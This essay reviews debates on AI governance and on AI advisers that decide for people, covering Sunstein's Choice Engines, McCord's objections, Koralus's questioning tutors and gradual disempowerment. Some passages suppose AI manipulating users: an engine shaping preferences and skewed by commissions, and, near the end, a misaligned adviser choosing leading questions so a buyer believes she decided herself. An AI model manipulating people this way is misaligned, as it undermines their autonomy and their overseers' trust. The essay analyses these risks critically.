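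Some safety researchers ask for international control of AI. In May 2025 Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that governments build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development internationally. They wanted this to lead to a coordinated halt in work on the most capable systems. Preparing for a halt is far less burdensome than halting, so people who think the risk is fairly low could support the preparations without supporting the halt.

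A halt would also need inspectors. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, warns in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and that developers might disguise the training of a new model as ordinary use of an old one. Inspections intrusive enough to catch this could concentrate power. A halt could also entrench today's leading labs, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested weapons. Barak still wants research into verification, and he thinks governments should consider a verified pause as one option.

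### People who fear both catastrophe and control

Barak argues more broadly that a measure against one danger can make another worse. In his scenario, terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and restricts new models to the labs and to national security. China starts its own secret programme, and the two countries grow more afraid of each other until one believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first.

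Barak therefore prefers narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, so he considers getting it to defenders at least as important as blocking attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons, so he would have models refuse dangerous requests to buy time for improving DNA screening, vaccines and the early detection of viruses. He works for a company that sells access to its models and so has an interest in their wide distribution, but his distinction between the two dangers is useful even to people who think he is too optimistic about either.

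Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, reaches a similar position because he fears concentrated power. He and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could create an "intelligence curse". Once it can do people's work, governments and companies lose their incentive to invest in them, much as the rulers of many oil-rich states neglect citizens whose labour they don't need. Putting AI under one authority to prevent a catastrophe could cause this. But a catastrophe would also frighten governments into centralizing, so Drago and Laine want defensive technology that makes a catastrophe less likely, and then wide access to AI. If they are right, people who fear central control have their own reason to work on catastrophic risk.

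Their plan depends on people being able to choose which technologies arrive first. Drago argues that they can in *Technocalvinism* (2025), a guest essay for Cosmos that answers Mechanize, a company that considers full automation inevitable. His best example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported until it could compete with fossil fuels on cost. This shows that societies can speed up a safer alternative. It is weaker evidence that they can stop the dangerous technology in the meantime, since people kept burning coal and oil for all those years.

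Chalmers concedes more to central control than his essay on planning suggests. In *When Decentralization Fails*, he criticizes activists who want affected communities to own and govern AI. He asks who would count as the community, and what would stop an organized minority from capturing it. He would rather have many overlapping institutions, each with limited authority. For example, a medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, and insurers could charge careless practices more. He draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and water, in some cases for centuries. In eastern Spain, local associations divide each canal's water, and a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between communities.

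But Chalmers accepts that some problems need "a degree of either state or interstate coordination". His examples are thresholds for certain dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He also accepts that local institutions, however many there are, cannot break up the concentration of power in the few labs that build the most capable models.

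These are among the tasks that safety advocates most want a central authority to do. Ostrom's work also suggests why doctors and insurers couldn't do them. In the commons that lasted, the people who made the rules used the resource and bore the consequences. Oncologists who use AI fit that description fairly well, although one reader warned that workers might call a technology unsafe just to protect their jobs. But a catastrophe would mostly harm people who have no say in what a lab builds.

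The two camps are closer on central control than McCord's 2025 paper implies. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* recommends spreading power widely while avoiding highly fragmented governance, and Chalmers reaches roughly the same conclusion. *Come to Oxford Stanford to work on decentralized AI security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, announces the Institute for Decentralized AI, a Cosmos project that will work mostly on security in its first year. The AI Safety Fund is paying for it.

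### Two attempts at control in 2026

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of one of its own models at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

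A government can evidently restrain a leading developer without a world sovereign or even a licensing law. It is much harder to say whether this restraint made anyone safer. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders have little basis for judging what danger, if any, the withdrawal averted. Published rules about specific risks, of the sort Barak favours, would at least let them check.

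Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that the labs themselves agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A lab could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. So few companies build such models that they might reach a deal, but each could gain by breaking it, and most of the people at risk would have no say in it. The labs would also have to decide what to measure, as Chalmers's planner does. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would lead labs to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

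## Whether AI should decide for people or train their judgment

Spreading AI among many owners would not remove McCord's main worry, because people could still let their own AI systems decide for them. He described this worry in August 2025 in Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*. The title comes from a joke on X about "Claude Boys", high-school students who carry Anthropic's assistant Claude everywhere and constantly ask it what to do. Hundreds of people online then adopted the identity for real.

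McCord would object even if Claude's advice were excellent. He thinks a good life consists partly in directing it yourself, including making your own mistakes, so better outcomes can't fully make up for having someone else direct it. In 2026 he made this argument against Cass Sunstein, the Harvard legal scholar who co-wrote *Nudge* and once oversaw regulation in the White House.

### Sunstein's case for Choice Engines

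A nudge makes people more likely to choose something without taking away their other options. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. But using the same nudge for everyone suits some people badly. Warning labels on sugary drinks have little effect on people with poor self-control, and mostly influence people who dislike them and don't need them.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) proposes "Choice Engines", AI systems that would tailor their help to each person. Suppose a woman is choosing between a car that costs $25,000 and uses $2,000 of fuel a year, and one that costs $28,000 and uses $1,200. Over eight years, the first costs her $41,000 and the second $37,600. If she looks only at the sticker price, she loses $3,400. Sunstein calls a cost that people impose on their future selves an "internality". A Choice Engine could warn her of this cost and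 of the harm her exhaust fumes do to other people.

Mill and Hayek defended free choice partly because they thought people know their own circumstances best. Sunstein thinks AI can supply the information people lack and correct for their biases. He would still leave them a great deal of freedom to choose, since different people care about different things, and he argues that AI used this way preserves autonomy and respects dignity. He warns that self-interested designers could exploit the same biases, and wants legal safeguards against manipulation.

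Sunstein imagines the law authorizing or even requiring the engines. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) also allows that the engines might require consumers to take account of harm to others. That requirement isn't paternalistic, because it protects other people from the buyer, so McCord's objection to paternalism doesn't apply to it.

### Better advice and weaker judgment

In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, McCord describes a car buyer who accepts an engine's recommendation. She gets a better car than she would have picked, but she hasn't weighed the options or asked herself what she wants. Doing this once is trivial, but McCord thinks that if she does it for every important choice over ten years, she will lose the ability to judge for herself. He relies on Mill's view that our mental and moral powers, like muscles, are "improved only by being used".

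Suppose, to illustrate the cycle with invented numbers, that the engine picks the better option 90 per cent of the time and she does so 80 per cent of the time, so she does better to defer. After ten years without practice, she is right only 60 per cent of the time and has even more reason to defer. Then the engine's owner starts taking commissions from car makers, and its accuracy falls to 70 per cent. Ten years earlier she would have done better to ignore it, but at 60 per cent she still does better to defer. McCord adds that she is also less likely to notice the change, because she has lost the judgment needed to detect it.

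So far she has lost only what McCord calls agency, the capacity to get what she wants, and only when she has no good engine to use. He cares more about autonomy, which is self-rule, or deciding by her own judgment what is worth wanting. If she prefers the car that burns more fuel, she may have overlooked the running costs, or she may simply love the car. Sunstein's engine is supposed to recommend what she would choose if she were well informed and free of bias, but somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. McCord thinks the engine would end up deciding this, and that each choice it guided would shape what she wanted next. Eventually its recommendations would match her preferences because it had shaped them. He calls this "constitutional drift", and a satisfaction survey couldn't detect it because she would be happy with her choices.

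Sunstein has long argued that nobody chooses in a vacuum, since even the weather influences what we do. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that this stretches the idea of "choice architecture" too far. Many old cities grew gradually without a plan, and it would be odd to conclude from this that urban planning is inevitable. I would add that the weather has no model of the person choosing and does not aim to produce any particular behaviour.

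McCord also accuses Sunstein of taking only half of Hayek's argument and leaving out the point of Chalmers's Walkman example, that some knowledge doesn't exist until people make choices. If most buyers followed the engine, it would have less to learn from, because more of the choices it observed would be ones it had recommended. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book on liberalism, finds a similar tension between his behavioural economics and his support for Hayek and for Mill's "experiments of living".

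But a person can lose a skill without losing self-rule. A buyer who tells the engine that she wants the lowest cost over eight years and room for three child seats has still decided what matters, even if leaving the arithmetic to the engine makes her worse at it.

### What the three studies measured

McCord cites three studies as early evidence that the cycle has begun. In the first, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. According to Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students at a school in Turkey attended four 90-minute sessions, each with a lesson, a practice period and an exam without help. During practice, one group used textbooks and notes, another used a standard chatbot, and a third used a tutor version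 that gave hints instead of answers.

With the standard chatbot, students did 48 per cent better than the textbook group in practice and 17 per cent worse in the exam. McCord reports both figures correctly but leaves out the tutor version. Students who used it did 127 per cent better than the textbook group in practice and about as well in the exam. The tool's design therefore made a large difference, which supports McCord's case for building AI differently and weakens any claim that AI help always harms learning.

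The experiment can't show that hints alone prevented the harm, because the researchers also gave the tutor version the correct solutions. The standard chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time, and students often copied its mistakes. That makes it a poor stand-in for a Choice Engine, which worries McCord because its advice is good. The exams also came straight after practice, so they show students failing to learn something new rather than losing an ability they already had.

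In the second study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 real tasks. The tasks came from projects the programmers had worked on for five years on average. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. McCord writes that the programmers believed they were 24 per cent faster, but that was their forecast before they began. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent. The gap between belief and result was therefore 39 percentage points rather than McCord's 43, which is still large.

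The slowdown finding is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported a second experiment that METR began in August 2025.

| Programmers | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 16 people | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, 10 of the same people | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
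| Second study, 47 new people | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include the possibility of no effect, and METR calls the data unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. This probably made AI look less helpful than it was. More recently, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot shows only that the newer model helped more than the older one.

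The refusals might interest McCord more than the speeds. One programmer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That suggests a habit of relying on AI, but neither experiment tested whether the programmers had become worse at working alone.

In the third study, *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues had people solve logic problems from the US law school admission test with AI's help, then estimate how many they had got right. On average, people overestimated their scores, and those who knew more about AI made less accurate estimates. McCord concludes that the people most used to AI were the most wrong about what it was doing to their "independent capacity". But these were estimates of scores achieved with AI's help, and the study did not track how AI affected people's ability to work without it.

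*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) gathers further research linking heavy or unreflective AI use to poorer monitoring of one's own thinking. As its title suggests, the review focuses on harms, so it can't show how they compare with the benefits.

McCord's three studies concern mathematics, programming, logic and people's estimates of their own performance. None of them measured judgment about ends. To test his claim, researchers could give people a Choice Engine for a year, then take it away and see whether their priorities had moved towards its defaults and whether they could still give reasons for those priorities.

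### Choosing to delegate

People sometimes have good reasons not to choose. In earlier work, Sunstein pointed out that many would rather leave decisions about health or retirement plans to an institution they trust, and that forcing them to decide can itself be paternalistic. A reader of McCord's essay on the Claude Boys made the related point that trusting a tool is also a judgment.

McCord could reply that delegating begins as a judgment but becomes a habit with repetition. But he conceded a good deal in his 2026 answers to readers, published by the Cosmos Institute. He defended autonomy there as a condition of having any moral commitments at all, since even a utilitarian who puts total welfare above individual judgment must use her own judgment to adopt that view. He also said that someone who freely chooses to obey divine command, as some religious traditions ask, is in a very different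 position from someone who never had the choice. If so, it is hard to see why a person couldn't also freely choose to let an engine pick her insurance.

This defence shows that people need enough autonomy to make commitments their own, but not that they need to exercise it in every purchase. Koralus, whose work McCord draws on, warns that too many decisions can overwhelm people and leave them unable to act. Someone who lets an AI choose her insurance may have more time to think about how to raise her children.

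Whether this harms her judgment depends on how far the loss of skill spreads. Mill's comparison with muscles helps McCord's case less than it seems to, since resting your arms doesn't weaken your legs. If judgment works the same way, people could delegate dozens of consumer choices and still judge their friends, politicians and careers as well as before. But if all these judgments rely on a general habit of asking "what do I actually want?", losing that habit in one area could weaken judgment in the others. I don't know which is closer to the truth, and the three studies don't settle it.

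McCord's remedy is also open to a version of his own objection. The tutor that withheld answers in the Turkish school was paternalistic, though few people mind that in a school. A car adviser that made an adult work through her priorities before recommending anything would also be steering her for her own good, and she might resent it. Its designers could let her switch the questions off, but McCord insists that an opt-out isn't enough to excuse Sunstein's engine. His best answer is probably that this adviser would leave her better able to decide for herself, while Sunstein's engine would keep her dependent. Tocqueville, whom he quotes, made the same distinction between a parent who prepares children for adulthood and a mild government that keeps citizens in permanent childhood. Even if that answer is right, adults may still resent software that tries to train them.

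### Who wants AI to do our moral reasoning

The Claude essay says that "serious thinkers" defend deference to AI on a much larger scale than the Claude Boys practise it. McCord sets out four arguments a supporter might give: people neglect large numbers and the distant future, their moral intuitions evolved for small tribes, they fail to coordinate, and they often act against their own preferences. An AI that did better on all four counts might seem to deserve obedience. The first two arguments use ideas common among effective altruists.

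But the only living thinker McCord names in support is MacAskill, whom he quotes as saying that we have almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like. That ignorance doesn't imply that we should hand moral reasoning to AI, and MacAskill himself has worried about AI making people dependent.

Bostrom would have been a better example. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* proposed a principle of epistemic deference, which holds that a superintelligence would be more likely than we are to have true beliefs on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion where we can. He applied this to choosing the system's values, since our own moral views may be badly wrong. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster, an idea he called "coherent extrapolated volition". This closely resembles Sunstein's well-informed,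 unbiased chooser, and McCord's question about who decides what counts as a correction applies to both. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about what goals to give a superintelligence, not about whether people should consult a chatbot on personal decisions such as careers. I would not attribute even their narrower view to effective altruists in general.

### AI that asks questions

Koralus wants AI to behave more like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure a student has faced the main questions about a subject but doesn't try to make her agree with him. Suppose she thinks knowledge is justified true belief. He asks about a man who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. The man's belief is true, and he has a good reason for it, but most people say he doesn't know what time it is. If the student then changes her mind, the new view is her own, even though the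 tutor raised the question.

Koralus calls what she is seeking "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which her judgment would survive the relevant questions if she considered them. His example is a man in a hurry who usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after careful thought. A banner showing the day's most popular dish makes him afraid of missing out, and he orders something he wouldn't choose on reflection. The banner made his decision worse by his own standards, even though it took away none of his options and the company behind it may have meant well.

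An adviser built on this model might ask the car buyer how often she carries passengers, or whether she would still want the car if nobody saw her driving it. It would limit its questions, because endless questions would paralyse her. Koralus also wants people to own and control their systems, keep their deliberations private and choose among competing products. He argues that personalized nudges would be hard for the public to scrutinize, since everyone would see something different. His own adviser would be highly personalized too, so outsiders would find it just as hard to check what it asked.

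Koralus accepts that a skilful manipulator can also use questions, and says that an AI must itself seek the truth if it is to help people find it. As an early sign that such systems are possible, he cites an experiment in which conversations with AI lastingly weakened belief in conspiracy theories. But the researchers had told the AI to argue people out of their beliefs, which is closer to the persuasion he wants to replace.

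Education research offers better support. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI mentoring helped disadvantaged students regulate their own learning when its designers forbade it to supply answers and made it prompt reflection. McCord fears that Choice Engines would leave good judgment to people who already have it, but this finding suggests that careful design might help the others catch up, at least in school, where adults supervise the use of AI.

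Cosmos has funded two tools in this area. Priori shows users the hidden assumptions in their exchanges with an AI model, and in 2026 McCord said that two grantees, Steven Molotnikov and Cathy Fang, were studying how it and similar interfaces work in practice. DeliberationBench compares how AI shifts people's opinions with how discussion among a diverse group shifts them, which helps check whether a model pushes opinion in a strange direction. But a good score wouldn't fully address McCord's concern, because a model could lead people to the conclusions they would have reached through discussion without giving them any practice at it.

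McCord's own children practice their judgment with a human tutor. In weekly sessions, the tutor asks them questions such as how a bird differs from a plane, and who is right when their father and an AI disagree.

### Gradual disempowerment

Researchers concerned with existential risk have their own version of McCord's worry. In January 2025, before either of his essays on deference appeared, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that if AI gradually replaces what people contribute to governments, markets and culture, people may permanently lose influence over their future, and that this would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died and no AI staged a coup. Their argument resembles Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse", in which institutions neglect people they no longer need, but it also covers culture.

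So McCord and existential-risk researchers both fear a slow slide into dependence, but they differ more over what would stop it. McCord starts with the individual's judgment, but a worker with excellent judgment still loses her bargaining power if her employer no longer needs her. Competition also makes dependence harder to avoid. Koralus partly recognizes this when he says that people who refuse powerful AI may fall behind those who use it. A company whose managers think through every decision could lose to one whose managers accept whatever the AI recommends. Better questions won't remove that pressure, and the managers might need a rule that binds their competitors too.

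Questioning tools also offer little protection against a misaligned AI. Such an adviser can choose questions that lead the buyer to the conclusion it is aiming for, and she will feel that she reached it herself. A misaligned system that can act directly in the world may not need to persuade her. Koralus's proposal requires a truth-seeking AI, so it depends on alignment research as much as McCord's call for systems that people can correct. But alignment research also depends on human judgment, since it needs people who can tell when a model's work is wrong. An engineer who has approved a model's suggestions for years without checking them would be poorly prepared to do this.
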